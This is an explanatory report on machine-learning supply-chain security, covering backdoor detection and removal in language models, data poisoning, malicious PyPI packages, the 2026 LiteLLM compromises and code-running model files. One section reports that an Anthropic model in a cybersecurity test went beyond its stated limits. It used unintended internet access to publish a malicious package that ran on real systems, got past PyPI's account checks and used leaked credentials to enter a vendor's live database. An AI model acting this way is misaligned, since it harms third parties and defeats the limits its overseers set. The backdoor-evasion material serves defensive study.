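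Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search for triggers, but the final check used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so somebody still had to decide what kind of bad behaviour to look for. A LessWrong post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, explains why this is hard to avoid. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, but it is harmless, and a search for every such conditional behaviour would find many more harmless ones.

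Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are also easier for the scanner to find. In one small model, a single token from the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that substitute words worked in place of the original triggers. But similar-looking triggers failed 93% of the time in a poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model for such precision.

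Triggers that are a topic or a situation are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting, so they tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals, given knowledge of the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

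Backdoors can also be detected while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor took effect. Its AUROC was above 99%, so a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The models tested were laboratory models, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might train the backdoor to evade it. For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each command before it runs, because this works whatever the trigger is.

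Microsoft's scanner would not help the pump vendor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the experiments covered only language models and that the scanner needs the model's files. The scanner also looks only for learned backdoors; malicious code inside a model file requires ordinary malware scanning. Older methods that reconstruct a trigger by working backwards from each possible output may suit the detector better. Bullwinkel and colleagues say these methods can be effective for classifiers with few output classes, and the detector has two.

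### Retraining on trusted data

Retraining from scratch on trusted data removes a backdoor but gives up the savings that made a pre-trained model attractive. Most proposals therefore continue training the suspect model on clean examples. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences applied after training as relying on access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. The pump vendor could use recordings from the utility's own plant as that dataset.

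Results conflict on whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Hu and colleagues found that three stages of clean training made almost no difference to their strongest backdoor. The two backdoors differ both in when the model learned them and in how much poisoned data was used, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A buyer cannot tell from ordinary tests whether cleaning has removed a backdoor.

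More specialised retraining may work better. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose adding known backdoors to a suspect model. They observed that unknown backdoors then cluster with the known ones in the model's internal representations, which allows further training to remove both. Finding where a model recognises a trigger is not enough by itself, because in the experiments of *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response.

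### Sensor and other industrial data

Evidence on industrial data is limited. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) note that most security research on industrial anomaly detectors examines attacks on a finished model, and that earlier poisoning work focused on detectors that keep learning while they run. They tested 11 detectors on SWaT, a public dataset of readings from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and staged attacks.

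These detectors learn only what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. The researchers contaminated the normal training data mainly by adding attack readings labelled as normal and by adding random noise to genuine normal readings, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. Noise did little harm, while the mislabelled attack readings did the most, especially to detectors that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours.

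The arithmetic of a nearest-neighbour detector explains this. In a common version, the anomaly score of a reading *x* is its distance to the *k*th closest training example:

score(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x*₍ₖ₎‖

If *k* is 5, five planted readings very close to *x* bring the score almost to zero, whether the training set holds a thousand readings or a million. Methods that summarise the whole dataset, such as principal component analysis, were less affected because a few readings hardly shift the summary. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination.

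Ozbek and colleagues did not plant backdoors or optimise their poisoned data, so a capable attacker might do more damage. They also set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a plant with contaminated records may not have. Their 1% level is roughly 2,800 readings, so the experiment does not show what a few dozen carefully chosen ones would do. The pump detector also differs from theirs because it learns from labelled examples of both healthy and failing pumps.

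### Percentage limits on contamination

A buyer might want a contract to limit contamination to 0.1% of a dataset. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is more than 600 times the number that created a backdoor. The limit also allows more contaminated documents as the dataset grows, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same.

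Checking compliance by sampling would not help much either. If 250 poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of a dataset, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of encountering one, and would then have to recognise it.

The percentage of poisoned data does matter for some attacks. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share rather than the number. Hu and colleagues' backdoor weakened sharply at lower percentages, but they kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number of poisoned documents fell too and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A percentage is also a reasonable way to limit accidental labelling errors, which tend to be scattered and partly cancel out, but an attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction.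 Limiting how many examples any one unvetted source may contribute would restrict the number of poisoned examples directly, although an attacker with many accounts could get round it.

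## How malicious code travels through software packages

Malicious code in a package can run before installation finishes, with the permissions of whoever started it, whereas poisoned data has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. The pump vendor's 60 packages come from PyPI, where anyone with a free account can publish.

### From a package name to running code

Developers often ask for a range of versions, such as "1.26 or later", and leave the choice to the installer. In the simplest case it takes

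chosen version = max{*v* : *v* is on the registry and meets every requirement}

Package installers usually choose the newest version of a package that meets all requirements, including those set by other packages, because two packages may need the same third one. This rule brings users bug fixes without any effort on their part, but it also lets anyone who can publish under an existing package name reach users whose requirements accept newer versions. In November 2026, an attacker published malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. According to *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, by the security company Aikido, a requirement of "1.26 or later" was enough to pull them in.

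The installer then downloads each package as either a wheel, which it only unpacks, or a source distribution, which it must first build. Building can run instructions written by the publisher. Averlon's security advisory *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* confirms that installing a source distribution runs its build instructions, while installing a wheel runs none of the package's code. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) records that a fake package called nebulallm ran harmful code during installation in October 2026.

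Malicious code can next run at import, when a program loads the package and Python runs its `__init__.py` file. Developers do not have to import a transitive dependency themselves for this to happen, because the package that needs it usually imports it.

Code can also run when the Python interpreter, the program that executes Python code, starts. The interpreter checks the installed packages for a type of startup file that can contain code. The malicious agent-framework releases added such a file, so their code ran every time Python started, even if no program imported the package (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*).

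| Step | Can the package's code run? | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version resolution and download | Not for a wheel; preparing a source distribution may run build code | none described here |
| Installation | Yes, for a source distribution | nebulallm |
| Import | Yes | mistralai |
| Interpreter start | Yes, if the package installed a startup file | agent-framework |

### Names that lead to the wrong package

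The simplest way to get malicious code installed is to publish it under a name that people mistake for a genuine package's. Eriksen's *Malicious PyPI Packages spellcheckpy and spellcheckerpy Deliver Python RAT* describes two packages from January 2026 that imitated pyspellchecker, a genuine spelling library. Both named its real author and linked to his code repository. The attacker used the Basque dictionary file to hide code that downloads a remote-control program. The first three versions had nothing to start that code, so running them as a test would have revealed nothing wrong. A later version of spellcheckpy started it on import.

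A fake package can also do everything the original does. OSV's *Malicious code in syncagents (PyPI)* describes a June 2026 package that copied the Python code of another package, agentsync, word for word. The copy added an undocumented Windows program file of about 2.9 megabytes, which loaded when the package was imported.

Attackers can exploit name clashes between private and public registries without relying on anyone to misspell a package name. Many organisations keep their own packages on a private registry and set the installer to search PyPI as well. If an attacker publishes a package on PyPI with the same name and a higher version number, the installer may choose the attacker's package. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

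PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine learning libraries, had such a clash in December 2022. Its nightly builds, which are test versions published daily, needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and for about five days Linux users who installed a nightly build with the standard installer got that package instead. It collected files from their computers, including keys for logging in to other machines. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch. Strobes' *fwk-amigapython* (2026) classed a malicious PyPI package from March as dependency confusion, but the entry has too little detail to show whom the package targeted.

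An attacker can also register a package name that people refer to but nobody owns. The name may appear in outdated setup instructions, or a language model may have invented it while generating code.

### The package published by an Anthropic model

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had registered an unclaimed package name on PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. It found employee setup instructions that included installing a package that did not exist, and published a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on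 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic checks removed it.

The day after the disclosure, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that "the mechanics apply to almost every engineering team" and recommended products from StepSecurity, the company that published the post. The figure of 15 systems is accurate, but Anthropic later said it believed that all of them belonged to security vendors, which deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. The case therefore does not show that ordinary developers install an unknown package within an hour of its release.

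One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. As Sharma advises for scanners, a system that runs unknown code should hold no credentials that an attacker could use.

The later assessment also revised Anthropic's July explanation that the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such a strong claim based on the model's own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. In reruns, further hints that the internet was real did not stop the model, but an explicit statement that it had reached a live public machine stopped the upload by the original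 route. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published the transcript and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

The model settled on its plan within the first 70 of about 1,880 actions but did not upload anything to PyPI until around action 1,400. It spent much of the time in between looking for an email address and phone number to register with. PyPI's account checks slowed the attack considerably, but the model got past them by using a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

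### Stolen credentials and compromised build tools

An attacker who takes over a genuine package can reach even users who choose the right name. PyPI accepts uploads from anyone with a valid publishing token, a secret string used in place of the maintainer's password. Read reports that earlier in 2026 somebody stole the token for durabletask, a Microsoft library for running long automated tasks. The malicious code in the package ran when a program imported it. According to Aikido, the code could spread to other machines in the same Amazon cloud environment, and on computers with Israeli or Iranian settings it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

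In May 2026, a self-spreading program compromised the mistralai package, which developers use to call models from the French company Mistral. Mistral (2026) traces the attack to the compromise of TanStack, a separate software package, and says that a Mistral developer's device was affected. The malicious version, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for about three hours. On Linux, importing it downloaded and started a second program that gathered credentials; on other systems it did nothing. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the wider campaign affected over 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. Mistral's npm packages were among them, but their malicious code could not run because the attacker had left out a file.

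Reading mistralai's public source code would not have revealed the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's repository had no version 2.4.6 and that the upload bypassed the normal release process. Removing that version from PyPI did not remove every copy. Mistral told users to check their package caches, private mirrors and saved system images, any of which could reinstall it later.

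Attackers can also go through the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release. A pipeline often holds publishing credentials, so any tool that runs in it may be able to steal them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of LiteLLM and the communications library telnyx to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised.

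In 2024 an attacker exploited a flaw in the release pipeline of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The flaw allowed template injection, in which a pipeline copies text from an outsider into a command and then runs it. As a result, official releases secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users uncovered the attack. Some noticed that the version on PyPI differed from the public source code, while developers of other programs that used Ultralytics, such as the image generator ComfyUI, found miners running. The main discussion thread gathered more than 150 interactions as people worked out what had happened.

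### The agent-framework releases of November 2026

The attack on agent-framework lasted less than an hour. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, PyPI quarantined it at 21:06, but about two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI blocked at 21:16. Quarantining the first version evidently had not stopped the attacker from publishing. The second version also used different file names, so searching a computer only for the first version's files would have missed it.

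The two versions were available for about 39 minutes in total. Aikido puts the package's usual traffic at 190,000 downloads a month. If downloads were spread evenly over a 30-day month, the number in that time would be

190,000 × 39 / (30 × 24 × 60) ≈ 170

Some of those downloads would have been of older versions. Read found a firmer limit, because the malicious code sent the stolen data to a free public web service that recorded at most 50 requests. A computer could send data each time Python started, so the attacker could have received data from at most 50 computers through that service, and possibly fewer. Even one of those requests could contain working cloud credentials.

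How the attacker gained access is unknown. The project's repository contains no version 1.26.1. Its genuine releases include a wheel and a source distribution, but this one had only a wheel. Read takes this to mean somebody may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reported on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained the cause.

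### Keys and dependencies in machine learning projects

These attacks would work on almost any software team, but machine learning developers are attractive targets because of the keys on their machines. Developers rent computing power, download models and call commercial models over the internet, and each service needs a key. The malicious code in the agent framework looked for OpenAI and Hugging Face keys as well as cloud passwords. It also requested access tokens for 12 Microsoft cloud services, including Microsoft's AI services, and searched the settings of up to 300 other running programs.

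A stolen key can extend the attack from software to data. If the pump vendor's Hugging Face key permits uploads, a thief could replace the vendor's published model or vibration dataset, and the next customer would download the altered version from the vendor's real account. Aikido considers automated build pipelines the most exposed because they may reinstall packages on each run and often have access to powerful credentials.

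Every additional package is another way in. If each of *n* packages independently has a probability *p* of a malicious release in a given year, the chance that at least one of them has such a release is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, an invented figure, the chance that at least one package is compromised is 0.8% for the eight packages that the vendor's developers chose and 5.8% for all 60. The vendor is affected only if it installs the bad version. Real attacks are also not independent, since a program that spreads from project to project can compromise many packages in the same week.

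To study the problems that developers report, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, where many projects keep their source code. Only about 1% contained explicit security terms such as "vulnerability", but a trained classifier marked 312,868, or 14%, as security-related. The researchers tested the classifier on just 100 posts, 18 of them about security, so the 14% is a rough estimate.

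The problems in a sample of 753 security posts fell into 32 types, and incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent. An incompatibility can become a security problem when a team cannot install a repaired version of one package because another package needs the old version. These figures count what developers discuss, not how many layers of dependencies a typical project has or how many known vulnerabilities those layers contain.

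### Changing a model's output without changing its weights

Malicious packages are usually written to steal keys, but they can also interfere with the model. If the pump detector calculates a 10% probability that a pump is healthy, a package running in the same program could change that to 90% before the result reaches the screen. The weights file would still match its hash because it hadn't been changed.

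Machine learning software is a particularly convenient target for malicious code. A runtime is the program that carries out a model's calculations on a given processor. No runtime can support every type of processor by itself, so runtimes accept extensions from outside suppliers. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which runs and trains models on many kinds of hardware.

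The extension's main attack takes place during training, so it does alter the weights. An accomplice adds an image with a hidden mark to the training data. When the extension detects the mark, it multiplies that example's gradient by a large factor *k*, which changes the simple training step given earlier to

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − η*kg*ₜ

It also repeats the amplified gradient in later steps. With this help, a single poisoned image created a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. Without it, backdoors with so little poisoned data barely worked. The extension could also leak the training settings by hiding them in the finished weights or in the model's answers, and the researchers recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried. The extension also changed the outputs of a clean model already in use.

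Five malware scanners did not flag the malicious runtime extensions. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of public detection rules for such extensions, so better rules might catch some of them. How much an extension can access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime extensions have unusually broad access during training, while a plugin for TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models, receives only the inputs it declares.

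You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, left the model alone and replaced its source of random numbers. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. With the usual randomness in the later steps switched off, the result depends only on the starting noise *z* and the user's prompt *c*:

image = *f*(*z*, *c*)

Normally *z* is different each time. The malicious package instead supplies a fixed *z* that the attacker chose in advance to produce a particular picture from a particular prompt. When the user entered that prompt, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's picture exactly in 100 trials, with a similarity score of 1.00. A variant of the attack that controls every random number also works when the later steps are random.

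The attack in *DiffusionHijack* depends on the prompt, although the paper's summary states that it does not. With prompts the attacker had not anticipated, similarity was only 0.222 to 0.279, compared with 0.066 to 0.109 for unrelated noise, so the attack noticeably biased the picture but was far from controlling it.

The attack evades checks of the weights, but a user could notice it by entering the same prompt twice and getting the same picture, since a working generator should produce two different ones. You et al. also call the attack inherently undetectable, which is therefore too strong. Their defence takes random numbers from quantum hardware and passes them straight to the image program, bypassing the hijacked function. This reduced the average similarity on one version of Stable Diffusion from 1.00 to 0.183. An ordinary random number generator that the attacker had not reached should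 work as well, since the protection comes from avoiding the compromised code. Neither would help if the malicious package also overwrote the random numbers after the image program received them.

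## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies without separate code for each company. According to LiteLLM, it can call more than 100 models through a single request format. Developers install it as a Python library or run it as a gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to models and tracks their cost. PyPI reports 15 to 20 million installs a week.

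A gateway is a good target because it needs a working key for every model provider it calls. The Korean forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out that LiteLLM's gateway keeps these keys in a database, so a break-in at one server exposes all of them. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* notes that such servers also hold cloud credentials. The pump detector doesn't use a language model, but its vendor could still have LiteLLM on its machines. The security company SOCRadar lists MLflow, a tool for recording training runs, among the programs that can install LiteLLM as a dependency.

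Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 and again in October. The maintainers rebuilt their release process between the two attacks, and the October attacker published through the new process.

### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. On 19 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP used an account belonging to the project's automated tools to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub add-on and choose the add-on's version by its tag, a label attached to one state of the code. Anyone who controls a project can move its tags, and the attackers moved 75 of the add-on's 76. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the tags then pointed to the malicious release, so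 even projects that specified an older version received it.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, identifies three weaknesses that let attackers in through this check. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version. All its steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the credentials needed for publishing. Those credentials were permanent and stored in that environment as plain settings. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have prevented the theft.

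On 24 March the attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They uploaded both directly to PyPI without changing the public source code. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found no matching GitHub release for either version. Datadog Security Labs stress that this was the genuine package, not an imitation.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in a gateway file and ran only when a program loaded the gateway, so developers who used LiteLLM only as a library were safe. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran the code every time Python started, as the agent-framework releases later did. FutureSearch writes that this file ran during installation, but the code more likely ran at the next Python start, because the installer's Python process had started before the file existed. On most machines, the next start comes soon afterwards.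 Both versions collected cloud credentials, login keys for other machines and settings files that often contain passwords.

A bug in the startup file exposed the attack. The file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. An engineer whose machine froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published a warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that by 13:03 UTC someone had used the owner's account to close the warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots had flooded it with spam.

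### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, FutureSearch says 46 minutes, and PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, roughly three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's figure deserves the most weight, since PyPI imposed the quarantine. It received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when by the shorter accounts the packages were already gone. The download counts point the same way. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and FutureSearch 46,996, which over their respective periods comes to

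119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 per minute

46,996 / 46 ≈ 1,020 per minute

These rates are close enough to suggest that FutureSearch counted only the first part of a longer attack. If all 119,000 downloads had occurred in 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, well above the roughly 1,700 that PyPI gives as normal for all versions of LiteLLM combined. The maintainers told everyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, which was sensible whichever account is right.

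### Who escaped in March

Users who had pinned an older version were safe, but many developers had not. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. The largest group, 1,388 packages, set a minimum version but no maximum. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest.

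People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of the program and the software it needs) were also unaffected, because the maintainers build it from a list of exact versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. Users who built their own image that morning and let the installer choose the version were still exposed.

### The repairs

The maintainers released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March from a new pipeline, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments, and releases came from a separate repository, which made it harder for a scanner to reach the publishing credentials. The team also began signing its Docker images and made published version tags immutable on Docker's registry.

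The maintainers switched to Trusted Publishing for PyPI. Under this system, PyPI accepts uploads from one named release process on a service such as GitHub and gives that process a short-lived token. If LiteLLM had used it in March, the attackers would have found no permanent PyPI token to steal. FutureSearch wrote at the time that Trusted Publishing "would have prevented this", but added that an attacker could still succeed by compromising the release process on GitHub.

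### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for AI agents that propose code changes. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

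On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed permission to propose changes, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor authentication, so sensitive actions did not trigger another check. Over the following days the attacker ran automated jobs in internal repositories to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker searched other internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

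The attacker then tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. An approval requirement blocked the change at first, but the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and then made the change.

A release still needed two people. Normally an engineer started it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approved it. Earlier that week the maintainers had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release a version, because they wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

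Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the approval rule. But they also think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous log entries, and the stricter rule would have forced the attacker to leave at least one more. It is unclear whether anyone would have reacted to it, since the team learned of the attack only after the release was out.

On 21 October the official pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0. It appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, or 4:39 a.m. in California. The team found out about the compromise shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, 1 hour 44 minutes after it appeared. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people who had access to the registry hosting them.

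This time the compromise affected the official image. Cornelißen (2026) lists the affected tags in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. They include "latest" and "main-stable", so anyone who fetched the image with one of those tags that day could have received the malware. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

Version 1.107.0 stole credentials and gave the attacker continuing access. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a separate startup file for each purpose. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also covers both the theft and the loading of external code. According to Cornelißen, the malware took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and model providers' keys from the gateway's database.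 The Korean forum post warns users to delete the malicious files before installing the previous version over the bad one, and to replace every secret the machine could reach.

### Measured harm

Download counts overstate the number of victims, because one automated pipeline may download the same package many times, and a download does not prove that the malicious code ran. In August the threat intelligence firm CloudSEK announced that it had obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured in the March compromise. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that the files indicate possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations, but states that this is not a count of victims.

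Some coverage was less careful. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) turns the files into "over 430,000 CI/CD pipelines", although it does pass on CloudSEK's warning that the figures need independent verification. SOCRadar's analysis weakens the link to LiteLLM further. It found that 95% of the organisations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, and it describes those versions as the last stage of a five-day collection run that began with Trivy. That leaves about

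0.05 × 2,500 = 125

organisations that could have entered the data through LiteLLM, and some of those may have been late victims of the Trivy attack.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports findings on the October compromise from the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Wiz said this fitted a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

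### The safeguards compared

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious version of Trivy | Master key exposed in May and never revoked |
| Most damaging theft | Permanent PyPI token | GitHub token of the organisation's owner |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI | Official release pipeline |
| Safeguard in place | Security scan in the pipeline | Restricted repository, second approver, short-lived PyPI tokens, signing |
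| Why it failed | The scanner was the malicious component | The owner's token could override the restrictions, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens |
| What would have stopped it | Pinning Trivy, or keeping the token away from it | Revoking the key, or giving the agents a limited token |
| Official Docker image | Clean | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the account | 1 hour 44 minutes |

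The March repairs dealt with the weaknesses that the March attackers had used, and there is no sign that they failed at that job. They did not deal with an attacker who had the owner's powers. LiteLLM's first report on the October attack said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", which gives the defences too much credit. If three controls really are independent and fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three fail together with probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃. If one account can switch all of them off, and an attacker takes over that account with probability *q*, the chance of a malicious release becomes

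*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

In an example with invented figures, each of the three controls fails 10% of the time, and all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Adding an owner account with a 2% chance of compromise raises the total to about 2.1%, nearly all of it due to that account. A fourth control under the same owner would hardly change the result.

Users had one defence that would have worked both times. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. Both attacks lasted less than three hours on PyPI, even by the longest estimate. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception, and it does not protect Docker images. It also depends on somebody else finding the malware before the cooldown ends, and in March the malware was found only after a bug crashed a computer.

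### Changes since October

During the October investigation, the maintainers removed all but one member from their GitHub organisation and began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside services. They replaced the key for signing Docker images on 23 October. On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it no longer used a stored signing key. Each signature is now tied to the identity of the release process, so attackers have no permanent key to steal.

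The new method would probably not have exposed version 1.107.0. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), the 4 December instructions tell users to check that a signature came from the release process in LiteLLM's own release repository. In October the attacker changed what that repository fetched and then ran the genuine process, so a malicious image made the same way today would probably pass the check.

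## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Many model files contain code that runs when they are loaded, so loading one can give its author the same access to a computer as installing a malicious package. A developer who is careful with downloaded packages may still trust a model file because it looks like data.

### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

Python programmers often save objects with pickle, a format built into the language, and many PyTorch models use it. A pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python follows them in order and keeps the intermediate results in a stack. One instruction fetches a function by name, others put arguments on the stack, and another calls the function with those arguments:

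result = *f*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

In a harmless model file, *f* might be a function that builds an array of weights, with arguments giving the array's size and type. But the file's author can choose any function that Python can import. If *f* runs operating-system commands and *a*₁ is a command, Python runs that command during loading, with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. If the pump vendor's downloaded model were such a file, the command would run before anyone tested the model on a recording.

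### What number-only formats leave open

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store model weights and metadata, with no instructions for Python to execute, so they prevent the attack that pickle files allow. The weights can still contain a backdoor learned from poisoned data.

A model also needs a program to combine its numbers. A standard library provides this for common designs, but unusual ones may rely on Python code in the model's own repository. The widely used Transformers library can run that code if the user enables its `trust_remote_code` setting. Enabling it can therefore run a stranger's code even when the model's numbers are stored in a Safetensors file.

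Configuration data can have a similar effect. Keras, another machine learning framework, reads a description of a model's parts and builds them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in early 2025, that let attackers use this step to run code from Keras's supposedly safe format, even with "safe mode" on. Models for TensorFlow, a third framework, can include legitimate operations that read files or use the network. An attack built from these operations may not run until the model makes a prediction, after loading has finished without incident.

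Language models usually also come with a prompt template, the text that a program puts around each user's question. An extra instruction in the template could change every answer without changing the model's weights or running malicious code.

### How common unsafe and malicious files are

Pickle is still fairly common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month each. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these models included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month. The sample leaves out older and less popular repositories, where the share may well be different.

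Most pickle files are harmless. Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and recorded what each one did to the computer. Their tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened a connection through which an attacker could control the machine. The rate is

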